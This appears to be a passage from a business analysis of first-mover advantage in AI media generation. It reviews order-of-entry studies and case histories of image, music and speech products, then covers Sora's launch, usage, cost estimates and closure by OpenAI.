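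Raw averages from Mary Lambkin's 1988 study, which Robinson and colleagues reproduce, show a worse start for pioneers. In the first four years, pioneers' losses averaged 40% of sales, compared with 13% for early followers and 16% for late entrants. Among different businesses from the same survey programme, in years five to eight, pioneers had returns of 11%, early followers 6% and late entrants 4%. Heavy development spending helps explain the early losses. In a separate sample of start-up ventures, half of the first entrants spent more than 50% of their sales on research and development in the first two years, compared with about a tenth of followers.

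The losses Lambkin found in the first four years are hard to reconcile with the early profit advantage Boulding and Christen found. Part of the difference may arise because Boulding and Christen adjusted for firms choosing when to enter, while Lambkin reported simple averages. Both studies used PIMS data, which leave out businesses that had already closed.

Controlling for pioneers' existing strengths doesn't always shrink their estimated advantage. When Kalyanaram and Urban modelled the entry decision for packaged goods, the estimated penalty for late entrants grew.

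Studies disagree most about survival. Kalyanaram and colleagues concluded in 1995 that order of entry was unrelated to long-term survival, though they listed this among findings that needed more support. How new the product is may explain some of the disagreement. In *Market Pioneer and Early Follower Survival Risks*, Min, Kalwani and Robinson (2006) separated industrial markets that began with a really new product from those that began with an incremental improvement. Pioneers were often the first to fail in the really new markets, but they were more likely to survive than early followers in the incremental ones.

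Video generation in 2023 was closer to a really new market. Customers did not yet know what they would use it for, and developers did not know which design would work. When ByteDance launched Seedance in 2025, both questions had partial answers. On this evidence, Runway took a larger risk by opening first than a developer would now take by being first with a particular feature.

Closure can also be an ambiguous outcome. Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as a failure once it stopped selling under its original brand, even if its owners had earned a good return by then. Lieberman and Montgomery note in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) that many technology start-ups hope to be bought. Under Golder and Tellis's definition, a video start-up could therefore count as a failure if its buyer retired the brand, even if the sale had made its founders rich.

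### Markets where technology changes quickly

Competitors now follow pioneers into a market much sooner than they used to. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major product innovations in which the average time before the first competitor entered fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. In AI video, Runway had rivals within a year.

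*The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) found that pioneers in 34 categories of consumer goods had a larger lead in market share when followers took longer to enter. Second entrants needed more than two decades of competition to erase that lead. A video developer is unlikely to sell anything resembling its first model for that long.

Disk drives are a closer comparison, because makers replaced their products every few years. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suárez and Utterback, 1998) found that firms were most likely to survive if they entered in the few years just before the industry settled on a dominant design. Earlier entrants had often committed to designs that lost, while later ones faced established competitors. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a 2015 study by Suarez, Grodal and Gotsopoulos also found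 that entering during a certain window was a more reliable way to gain an advantage than entering first.

If the diffusion transformer is the dominant design in video, the entry window was open around 2023 and 2024, when both Runway and the first Chinese developers entered. The window may have stayed open longer if the dominant design is judged by what customers see rather than by the model's architecture, because the product kept changing, from silent clips to scenes with dialogue. Researchers usually identify these windows after an industry has settled, so the disk-drive result gives a developer little help in deciding when to enter.

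A new generation of technology can also wipe out an earlier lead. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2016 study of European mobile operators in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when third-generation networks arrived. Mobile generations last about ten years, whereas developers of AI video models may release several major versions in two years.

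According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung pioneered several successive generations of memory chips. It earned high profits at the start of each one, when it had a dominant market share and little price competition, and spent them on developing the next. This strategy requires a period of high profit in every generation. A video developer would have less to reinvest if rivals matched its model within weeks or sold a similar one for less.

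A pioneer's success also depends on whether other companies have the necessary companion products ready. Adner and Kapoor found that makers of chip-printing tools did badly when they moved early to a new generation before other companies had solved problems with the masks and light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use alongside the tools. A video developer could also be too early if its customers' editing software could not yet handle its model's output.

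Lieberman once drafted a study of whether going first had helped the dot-com companies of the 1990s, which may be the most natural comparison for AI video companies. He told UCLA Anderson Review that he gave it up because of problems he had found in other people's work. For example, he could not decide whether a firm that entered two days after another should also count as a first mover. He says that pioneering didn't help most of those companies, and that first movers in general "don't do well" on balance. He has followed the subject for four decades, but no published dataset supports his remark about dot-coms.

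Recent work on AI addresses the question indirectly. Fradkin found that new language models gain users quickly and level off within weeks. Ordinary consumer goods showed a similar pattern earlier. In eight categories that began in the 1980s, second entrants typically reached 89% of their long-term share by their eighth week on sale. A share that settles quickly may last for years, as it often did with toothpaste, or only until the next model comes out. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) gives a framework for distinguishing temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, but does not test it on a sample of past entrants.

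### Which results should carry over to video

The drug studies are the least useful guide to the video market. Hurwitz and Caves studied 56 drugs whose patents had expired and estimated that each extra year of effective patent life added about 1.6 percentage points to the original seller's market share. Doctors also kept prescribing familiar brands that cost more than twice as much as generics. Video developers have no comparable patent protection, and their customers can compare two clips for themselves.

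In a survey of 145 resellers of supermarket products, buyers viewed pioneering brands more favourably, which helps those brands get shelf space. An online service does not need shelf space, but a place inside a popular editing program or phone app may help it in a similar way. The company that controls the program or app decides who gets that place, and it may prefer its own model.

Early entry can still help where a product is easy to copy. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Richard Makadok's study of money market funds, which have neither patents nor high barriers to entry. The first fund of a given type had an average market share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. Peter Tufano found that investment banks that created new financial products also kept larger shares than their imitators, without charging more. But followers have many more chances to offer a visibly better product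 in AI video generation than in money market funds, which change little from one year to the next.

In Urban and colleagues' model, the second brand would have to spend 3.4 times as much on advertising as the pioneer every year to match it, or sell a product that scored 36% higher with customers who considered it. Scoring that much higher would be hard for a new fabric softener, but a new video model could plausibly do so for some uses, such as scenes with speech. The pioneer could then retake the lead with its next version.

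Pioneers in packaged goods gained share largely because more people tried their brands, an advantage that should also matter less in video. Kalyanaram and Urban estimated that order of entry had almost twice as much effect on whether people tried a brand as on whether they bought it again. Free credits and aggregators make it cheap to try a late entrant's video model. That leaves the smaller effect on repeat purchases, which will depend on how much of a customer's work is tied to one product.

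*Order of Entry and Business Performance* (Szymanski and colleagues, 1995) found that pioneers gained more share in fast-growing markets and in markets where customers bought often. AI video fits both descriptions. A study of 4,480 firms in China, summarised by Lieberman and Montgomery, also found that pioneers in high-growth industries had larger shares, but not higher profits. Pioneers that were large or committed a lot of resources did better on both share and profit, which suggests that being first would help Google or ByteDance more than a start-up.

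The results on profit probably carry over best, because they depend on costs that video developers also face, such as doing research that followers can learn from and persuading customers to buy. Runway began selling its first video models in 2023 and is still within the four years in which Lambkin's pioneers lost the most money, so heavy losses now would not show that it was wrong to go first.

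## What became of earlier launches in AI images, music and voice

AI images, music and speech are much closer comparisons for AI video than packaged foods or disk drives, because similar companies sold them in the same few years and anyone could judge the product by looking or listening. For each, this section covers who showed the technology first, who first let the public use it, who earned the most after about a year, and who leads in 2026.

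### Images

OpenAI announced its first image generator, DALL·E, in January 2021 and previewed a much better one, DALL·E 2, in April 2022. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the first users of DALL·E 2 were 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people, and OpenAI then admitted 1,000 a week. On 20 July it started charging and began to invite a million people from the waiting list. Anyone could sign up from 28 September, almost six months after the preview.

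OpenAI spent part of that time on safeguards, and its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists those in place by July. DALL·E rejected uploads containing realistic faces and requests for pictures of public figures, and OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from the training data. In September, OpenAI wrote that better safety systems had made wider access possible. Two strong rivals had opened by then, so OpenAI may also have felt pressure from them, but the dates alone aren't enough to show that.

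Midjourney, a small company in San Francisco with no outside investors, opened its beta to everyone on 12 July 2022. Its customers typed prompts in shared channels on Discord, where they could see what others were making. Stability AI followed in August with Stable Diffusion, which it had developed with university researchers and Runway. Stability AI published the weights, so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run the model for free.

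DALL·E mini, a free imitation by independent developers, was open to the public before either of them. It was already widely popular in June 2022, although its pictures were small and smeared. Whether it counts as the pioneer depends on how "pioneer" is defined, as with Trommer's light beer.

DALL·E probably had at least as many users as Midjourney in late 2022, despite its waiting list. It had more than 1.5 million active users on the day OpenAI dropped the list and more than three million by early November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Midjourney's Discord community had roughly one million members in August, by Contrary Research's count, and about two million in the autumn, but Discord counts everyone who has joined a channel, active or not. Even so, *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022), a blog post from the day the list was dropped,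 quotes a user of the forum Hacker News who found it amazing "how DALL-E missed the boat".

DALL·E is less likely to have earned as much. Customers paid $15 for 115 prompts, which produced about 460 images, or 3.3 cents each. At September's rate of two million images a day, that would have brought in $24 million a year if users had paid for every image. But each user also got 15 free prompts a month, so the 1.5 million users could have made 90 million images a month without paying, more than the roughly 60 million they were making in total.

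Midjourney pulled ahead over the following year. Its Discord membership grew from two million to 14.8 million, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6*, and customers paid between $10 and $120 a month. The technology news site The Information, which first reported the $200 million figure, put Midjourney's staff at 40. The Decoder attributed Midjourney's success to quick updates and a dramatic rise in quality. Midjourney had reached version 5.2 by then, while OpenAI was still selling DALL·E 2, which The Decoder called "completely obsolete". DALL·E 3 came out later in 2023.

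Midjourney's more recent revenue is much less certain. Latka's *Midjourney revenue* (2026) lists six revenue figures from other sources, including $300 million for 2024, from Forbes, and an outside estimate of $500 million for 2025. The same page gives Runway's revenue as $28 million, about a seventh of the ARR that 钛媒体 reported. Rankings of private AI companies based on such figures are unreliable.

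Stability AI benefited much less from its model. By early 2024 it was short of cash and behind on its computing bills. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March, and new investors put money in in June. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had left by then, and in August their new company, Black Forest Labs, launched a rival model called Flux. Stability AI fits Teece's account of an innovator without complementary assets.

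In May 2022, Google's researchers published Imagen, an image model, and reported that human raters preferred its pictures to DALL·E 2's. But Google released neither the code nor a public demo, because of possible misuse and the biased and explicit material in the model's training data. It did the same with Imagen Video that autumn. Customers got access to Imagen only in 2023.

The delay did not keep Google out of the market. In 2025, OpenAI and Google each added much better image generation to their chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million people had used ChatGPT's new feature in its first week. DALL·E 2 had taken seven months to reach three million.

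The Information reported in March 2026 that Midjourney was still profitable but might have to accept venture capital for the first time. The release of Version 8 had slipped from the end of 2025 to January, then February, then March. Midjourney's Discord following was 19.4 million, while Contrary Research had put it at 21 million in May 2025. This suggests a small decline, though the two counts may not be directly comparable.

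No company clearly leads in images now. In *The State of Generative Media 2026*, Li and Moore (2026) summarised data from fal, an aggregator for developers. Fal's business customers used a median of 14 different models. Li and Moore describe Flux as a natural choice for cheap images in bulk and Google's Nano Banana Pro as worth its price for advertisements and logos. The 14 models do not all compete with each other, because one job may use separate models to generate a picture, remove its background and enlarge it. Fal's customers, like OpenRouter's, may also be less loyal than most. Still, it is hard for any one developer to lock in a business that uses several models for a single picture.

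### Music

OpenAI was early in music too. In April 2020 it published Jukebox, which generated songs with rough singing, and released the code and weights. One minute of audio took about nine hours to generate. OpenAI never turned Jukebox into a product, and for more than three years customers who wanted AI music had only simpler services such as Boomy.

In December 2023, Suno opened a web app that turned a typed description into a finished song, and Udio followed in April 2024. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in June 2024 for training on their recordings.

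Suno's annual recurring revenue (ARR) nearly quadrupled in a year to $150 million, according to Palazzolo's *Music App Suno Nearly Quadruples Annual Recurring Revenue to $150 Million*, which implies about $40 million towards the end of its first year. In February 2026, Music Business Worldwide's *Suno* reported two million paying subscribers and an ARR of $300 million. That is $12.50 a month per subscriber, which is plausible for plans costing $10 and $30. Investors valued the company at $2.45 billion in November 2025 and at $5.4 billion the following June, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

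Suno's retention is much weaker. Only about 25% of its subscribers remain after 30 days, according to a Billboard report, carried by Radio X, on a Suno investor presentation that Billboard obtained. If that holds for each new group of subscribers, about three in four of those on monthly plans pay once and leave, so ARR greatly overstates what these subscribers will pay. ARR can keep rising only while Suno adds new customers very quickly, although people who stay past the first month probably leave more slowly.

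The lawsuits forced Suno to rebuild its product. It settled with Warner in November 2025 and promised licensed models. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026 and retired all its earlier models the same day. Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data, including recordings licensed from its partners.

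Suno makes two versions of every song, and it used records of which version people preferred to learn what they like. Those records did remain useful for a new model trained from scratch on other recordings, which is better evidence for a lasting feedback advantage than anything in the theory of language models. However, only Suno has described the benefit, and it has not said how large it is.

Universal and Sony have not settled with Suno. On 18 September they filed a second suit covering 60,202 recordings, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (PayAuthors, 2026). They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, or about $45 million to $9 billion for 60,202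 works. The upper figure is well above Suno's valuation, but courts seldom award the maximum and may count a whole album as one work.

Suno also lost a case brought by the German rights society GEMA in Munich in July, and the music publisher Round Hill is seeking damages that it estimates at around $1 billion. In November, groups that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks filed further suits, according to Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*. Suno's revenue so far is a poor measure of what its early launch was worth, because the courts have yet to decide a large part of the cost.

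Udio settled sooner, with Universal and Warner in 2025, but has gained less from it. It stopped letting users download the songs they made. Universal and Udio were still developing their joint platform in September 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

That month, Universal Music Group (2026) also announced a licence for ElevenLabs, a speech company that had entered music after both Suno and Udio. Their planned remix service will use only songs by artists who opt in. Universal has licensed this late entrant while suing Suno, the market leader, so a company that enters later and waits for permission can get recordings that an earlier one cannot. But Udio did not gain a large business by getting permission, and Suno already had a large audience when it negotiated its own licences.

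### Speech

Voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's speech, reached the public well before AI images. Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, showed in 2017 that it could copy a voice from about a minute of recordings, and soon let people copy their own voices online. Descript, which makes software for editing podcasts and video, bought Lyrebird in 2019 and used the technology in its product. Golder and Tellis would probably count Lyrebird as a failed pioneer. Meanwhile, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold ordinary synthetic speech through their cloud services.

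ElevenLabs, founded in London in 2022, opened its beta in January 2023. The company describes its first speech model as the first "to cross the uncanny valley" (ElevenLabs, 2026), meaning it sounded human without being unsettling. This is the company's own judgement, but customers had some reason to choose a newcomer over their existing suppliers.

Investors valued ElevenLabs at $9 million in its first funding round and at $22 billion by September 2026. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the company's annual recurring revenue had reached $700 million in November, up from the $600 million the company gave in September. *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026) had already reported $600 million in revenue in July, so either growth paused over the summer or the July figure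 measured something else.

Businesses account for 55% of ElevenLabs' revenue, and the company attributes much of its growth to agents that talk to customers and employees. Much of the revenue no longer comes from people making voice-overs, so, as with Runway, the original product earns less than the total.

### The outcomes compared

| | Images | Music | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to show it | OpenAI, with DALL·E (January 2021) | OpenAI, with Jukebox (April 2020) | Lyrebird, for voice cloning (2017) |
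| First to let the public use it | DALL·E mini and other free tools, then Midjourney (July 2022) | Boomy and others for simple tracks, Suno for whole songs from a prompt (December 2023) | Lyrebird (2017) |
| Earned most after about a year | Midjourney, about $200m a year (2023) | Probably Suno, ARR about $40m (2024) | No comparable figures |
| Leader in 2026 | None; OpenAI and Google have the largest audiences | Suno, ARR $300m (February) | ElevenLabs, ARR $700m (November) |
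| What became of the first to show it | Overtaken in 2023, back among the leaders through ChatGPT | Jukebox never became a product | Sold to Descript in 2019 |

Three markets are too few to estimate how often any strategy works, and the companies people know about are mostly the survivors. Midjourney, Suno and ElevenLabs are famous because they succeeded, while many image apps and voice start-ups that launched just as early have closed without anyone writing their history. The cases are more useful for finding exceptions, because one well-documented exception shows that an explanation doesn't always hold.

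### First access, quality and distribution

Being first to give the public access is the weakest of the usual explanations for commercial success. DALL·E mini, Jukebox and Lyrebird were all open to the public before the products that later made money, and none of them became a large business. ElevenLabs, one of those later products, entered more than five years after Lyrebird. Stable Diffusion gave people more access than any rival, since they could run and alter it themselves, but its developer nearly ran out of money.

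Suno and Midjourney better fit the idea that launching first helps. Suno opened four months before Udio and remains far more prominent, though with only one pair of companies, this could easily be chance. Midjourney opened eleven weeks before OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL·E, but only eight days before OpenAI started selling DALL·E credits and inviting people in large numbers. An eight-day lead can hardly explain Midjourney's success in 2023, particularly as DALL·E had plenty of users in the meantime.

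Quality at entry better explains why Jukebox and DALL·E mini did not last, and it may explain why ElevenLabs could beat larger companies. DALL·E 2 is the main exception. The same Hacker News user who thought it had missed its chance wrote that at launch it "had no equal", yet a year later Midjourney was the market leader. Imagen is a different kind of exception. It was a better model, but it could earn nothing while its developer kept it private.

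DALL·E 2's commercial results are easier to explain by how fast it improved after launch than by how good it was at launch. Midjourney released one version after another while OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on sale for well over a year. But commercial success may partly explain faster improvement, because a company with many paying customers can afford to train new models. Midjourney also had chips to train them on, as its founder, David Holz, had started buying graphics cards in bulk in 2021, before they became scarce.

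Distribution explains the image market after 2025 much better than it explains the earlier market. ChatGPT and Gemini already had huge audiences, so their users could make images without looking for another product. Better models also helped, but they arrived at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from each.

Speech is the clearest exception to the pattern that wider distribution brings success. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had far more business customers than ElevenLabs but still lost ground to it. A start-up can also reach customers through another company's platform, as Midjourney did through Discord, to which it paid a share of its revenue. Clark's *Discord's Midjourney Deal Could Supercharge Its Revenue* describes the arrangement as lucrative for Discord.

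Music may soon provide a better test of whether launching early matters. In May 2026 Spotify and Universal agreed to let Spotify's subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by some of Universal's artists. Spotify would enter more than two years after Suno, with a much larger audience and a licence Suno has not been able to get. If many of Suno's subscribers then switch to Spotify, that would suggest distribution and licences are more valuable than an early start, unless Spotify's tools are also better.

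## Sora from first showing to closure

OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2 to great acclaim, then lost its lead to a company that improved its product faster. Its start in video was even more famous. Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, who had become friends while finishing doctorates at Berkeley, joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that could simulate the physical world. Their preview of Sora in February 2024 caused a stir, according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article that draws partly on unnamed insiders. The preview showed woolly mammoths crossing a snowfield and a woman walking through Tokyo at night. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited people on X to send in prompts and posted the resulting clips.

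Customers got access to Sora in December 2024, almost ten months after its first showing, as part of ChatGPT's paid plans. OpenAI did not charge separately for it, so nobody outside the company can tell how much this first version earned.

The Sora team worked separately from the researchers behind ChatGPT, and some former employees called it a startup within a startup. OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how the company divided its chips. According to Jin and Toonkel, some researchers were surprised by how many went to Sora, which made little money and did nothing to improve the language models.

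### The app and its users

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which added dialogue and sound effects, along with an iPhone app with a TikTok-like feed of short clips. Users could scan their faces and appear in the clips. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) said the original Sora was in many ways "the GPT‑1 moment for video", after OpenAI's first, little-known language model. The company thought Sora 2 might be the "GPT-3.5 moment", after the model behind the first ChatGPT. According to AP (2026), OpenAI hoped to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok and YouTube.

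Many people downloaded the Sora app in its first week, although new users needed an invitation. Storyboard18's *Sora’s first-week downloads rival ChatGPT’s iOS launch, despite invite-only rollout* (2025) cites estimates from Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, of 627,000 iPhone downloads in the first seven days, compared with 606,000 for ChatGPT's iPhone app. The comparison slightly favors Sora, because people had already been using ChatGPT in their browsers for months when the ChatGPT app came out.

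Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* lists Appfigures' monthly estimates up to January. iAfrica reports the February figure, and Dataconomy reports the figures for in-app spending.

| Month | Downloads (millions) | Spending in the app |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 | — |
| October 2025 | 2.5 | — |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | — |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | $540,000 |
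| January 2026 | 1.2 | $367,000 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 | — |

The early download figures are uncertain. The app was out for only one day in September, and half a million downloads that day are hard to reconcile with 627,000 in the whole first week. The decline after November is much clearer. Downloads fell by 32% in December, when people get new phones and most apps gain downloads. November's peak may overstate interest in the app, since by then the count included Android phones as well as iPhones.

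Fewer people used the app than downloaded it. Jin and Toonkel cite data from the web analytics firm Similarweb, in which worldwide users peaked at roughly a million soon after launch and later fell below 500,000. Kotaku and other outlets describe these figures as daily counts. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports estimates from another tracking firm, Sensor Tower, of 4.7 million monthly users for Sora in March 2026 and 7.8 million for Kling.

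OpenAI declined to give Forbes usage data, so retention can only be guessed from outside estimates. If fewer than 500,000 of 4.7 million monthly users opened Sora on a given day, the average user opened it on at most about three days a month. That is very low for an app meant to compete with TikTok. The calculation combines two firms' estimates, possibly from different months, and does not measure how many of March's users had also used the app in February. However, download figures also suggest low retention. By the end of February, the app had almost 11 million downloads, more than twenty for each daily user.

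Why people left is less certain. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) partly blames the limits OpenAI added after complaints about clips of celebrities. TheWrap's *RIP Sora* argues that the excitement was already fading when OpenAI promised to protect copyrighted characters, and that the clips had become a gimmick. Both explanations could be true. Downloads still rose in November, after OpenAI began tightening its rules in October. This is slight evidence against the first explanation, but the Android launch may have caused the rise.

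### The Disney agreement

Sora's audience was shrinking when Disney became its biggest partner. On 11 December 2025, Disney agreed to a three-year licence that would let Sora's users make clips with more than 200 of its characters. The licence covered animated and creature characters but no actors' faces or voices, according to Bloomberg's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025). Disney expected users to start making the clips in early 2026 and planned to show a selection on its streaming service, Disney+.

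Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which would have bought 0.2% of the company at its $500 billion valuation. Disney was to take its licence fee in warrants (rights to buy shares later) instead of cash, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Disney had bought its stake, but also that the deal was not yet final. A source told Axios that in the end no money changed hands.

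The agreement offered OpenAI the kind of complementary asset that Teece thought innovators needed. The licence would also have been hard for a rival to match, since only the day before, Disney had sent Google a letter accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale". OpenAI had also begun testing a business version of Sora, which Disney expected to use from the spring for marketing and special effects. In March, many Disney executives learned less than an hour before the public that Sora was closing. Three months was too short to find out whether famous characters could have brought users back.

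### What Sora earned

News reports give two figures for the app's total revenue, $1.4 million and $2.1 million. Both come from Appfigures, and they differ because they cover different periods. Dataconomy reported the first, which runs to late January 2026 and includes $1.1 million from the United States. Ubergizmo (2026) and iAfrica reported the second after OpenAI announced the closure, and it covers the app's whole life to that point. Two more months at January's rate of $367,000 a month would have added about $0.7 million, which matches the difference between the two figures.

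Both figures cover only what people spent inside the app, mostly on extra clips, and OpenAI presumably had to give Apple and Google a share of that. They leave out what other companies paid to use the model through its API, the interface that lets outside software send it requests. A ten-second Sora 2 clip cost $1 through the API.

They also leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, which according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* brought in most of Sora's revenue. Subscribers paying $20 a month could make longer clips than free users, and those paying $200 could use a better model. How much of that revenue can be credited to Sora depends on how many subscribers would have left without it. For example, someone who subscribed to write emails and made two videos in October added nothing to OpenAI's income by making them.

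### Two figures for the cost

Reports of Sora's cost range from about $1 million to $15 million a day. The lower figure comes from a person familiar with the matter, who told Jin and Toonkel that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day". This is a loss, meaning costs minus revenue, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* and others reported it as a cost. The difference is small if revenue includes only users' spending in the app, which came to about $17,000 a day in its best month, but it could be larger if the source also credited Sora with some subscription revenue. Jin and Toonkel do not say which months the figure covers or whether it includes training.

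The higher figure started as what Forbes (2025) itself called "back-of-napkin math", published on 10 November, six weeks after the app's launch. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that a ten-second clip needed 40 minutes of chip time at just under $2 an hour, or about $1.30. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis supplied the assumption that a quarter of users posted ten clips a day. Forbes applied both to an estimated 4.5 million app users:

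4.5 million × 25% × 10 clips × $1.30 ≈ $14.6 million a day

The number of users is the least reliable part of the estimate. A quarter of 4.5 million is about 1.1 million people posting every day, but Similarweb's count of everyone who used Sora, including those who only watched, peaked at about a million. The 4.5 million looks more like the number of people who had ever installed the app, since Forbes put downloads at four million by the end of October. The same formula gives much lower costs with Similarweb's figures.

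| Users assumed | Clips a day | Cost a day at $1.30 a clip |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million (Forbes) | 11.3 million | $14.6 million |
| 1 million (peak, Similarweb) | 2.5 million | $3.3 million |
| 500,000 (later, Similarweb) | 1.3 million | $1.6 million |

These lower results are also rough. People who open the app on a given day are more likely to post than people who only have it installed, so more than a quarter of daily users may post. Forbes left out drafts and blocked clips, which also cost money. But ten clips a day is a lot, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts the free allowance at about five. Even so, using daily users in the formula removes most of the gap between the two published figures.

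The insider's figure deserves more weight, although it comes from one unnamed person. Forbes was open about its guesswork, but others repeated the number without the caveats. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) started from $15 million a day and guessed that Google was probably spending a similar amount on Veo.

The explanation for the closure depends partly on which figure is right. At $15 million a day, Sora would have cost more than a quarter of the $20 billion a year that OpenAI was projecting in revenue, and almost any company would have had to act. At $1 million a day, it would have lost less than 2% of that sum. Forbes reported that OpenAI as a whole had lost over $12 billion in the previous quarter, or about $130 million a day, so saving $1 million a day by closing Sora would barely have reduced its losses.

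If the whole $1 million a day had gone on chips at $2 an hour each, it would have kept about 21,000 of them running day and night. OpenAI could raise more money more easily than it could find that many spare chips.

Even the smaller loss would have been hard to cover with subscriptions. Sora would have had to bring OpenAI another 1.5 million subscribers at $20 a month, equal to about a third of the app's monthly users in March, and generating their clips would have added to the cost.

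### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI announced the closure on X on 24 March 2026. It shut the app and website on 26 April and the API on 24 September. Its help page, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, explains how to export clips but gives no reason for the decision. Customers with unused credits could spend them on Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

The company's other statements were brief and mostly about computing power. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson cited growing "compute demand" and said the research team would continue to work on simulating the world, to help build robots. Another spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was giving its computing power to whatever produced the most long-term economic value. Peebles had already written on 30 October that the economics were "completely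 unsustainable". None of these statements mentioned copyright, deepfakes or the loss of users.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees a week earlier that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business customers, according to a CNBC report cited in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI needed chips for products based on a new model, code-named Spud, and was losing business customers to Anthropic, whose coding tool had become popular with software engineers. The Sora team was about to train a new model that would make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled it after working out the cost.

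The shortage of chips is the best-supported reason for the closure, because OpenAI and the unnamed insiders agree on it and it fits the decision to close more than the social app. If the app had been the only problem, OpenAI could have shut it and kept selling video through ChatGPT and the API. It initially planned to keep video in ChatGPT, but gave that up too. However, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an obvious reason to talk about better uses for its chips instead of a product people had stopped using.

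Falling use would by itself have lowered the cost of running Sora, since each clip cost money to make. But it weakened the case for accepting losses, because OpenAI had been giving clips away in the hope of building an audience it could later charge or show advertisements to. By March, Sora 2 Pro had also dropped to 19th in one ranking of video models, so OpenAI would have had to pay for a new model just to catch up.

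The role of copyright and deepfakes in the closure is harder to assess. Axios points out that closing Sora removed a category of legal risk before the share sale, but this is the outlet's own analysis and cites no one at OpenAI. The company had already restricted clips of public figures, and it gave up a licence from one of the world's most protective owners of characters. Legal trouble probably made the decision easier, but there is little sign that it was the main reason.

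### Fame and OpenAI's other options

Few AI products have had as much early attention as Sora, but it didn't keep people coming back, which shows that early attention doesn't guarantee a lasting audience. Sora is weaker evidence about the effects of being first to market, because other companies were selling AI video generators before OpenAI was.

OpenAI was also unusual in that it could move the chips it used for Sora to coding tools that businesses were eager to pay for. Sora's nearly five million monthly users might have looked promising to a start-up with nothing else to sell. Runway, which has no comparable business to fall back on, would have had to raise prices or limit free use before it gave up on video.

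ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou each own a large video platform, and Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) argues that this gave them training data and places where people already watched clips. OpenAI had neither, and had to build an audience for its feed from scratch. This is a plausible disadvantage, although ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and OpenAI never tested keeping video inside ChatGPT.

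Sora's users did not move to its rivals in large numbers right after its closure was announced. Over the following week, while Sora was still running, Kling's weekly users rose by about 100,000 (4%) to 2.6 million.

Peebles evidently still thinks there is money in AI video. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that he was starting a company with the veteran Hollywood producer to train video models for filmmakers. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a summary of The Information's reporting published on the Chinese site DoNews, said that a month later OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora over to them as a professional tool. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights. Founders tend to be optimistic, but Peebles knew Sora's costs better than almost anyone, and he was now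 aiming at customers who might pay enough to cover them.

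## Entry dates set against revenue and usage

By the time OpenAI closed Sora, several other companies were selling AI video at an annual rate of hundreds of millions of dollars. Some had entered the market before OpenAI and some after, so their revenue can be compared with their entry dates.

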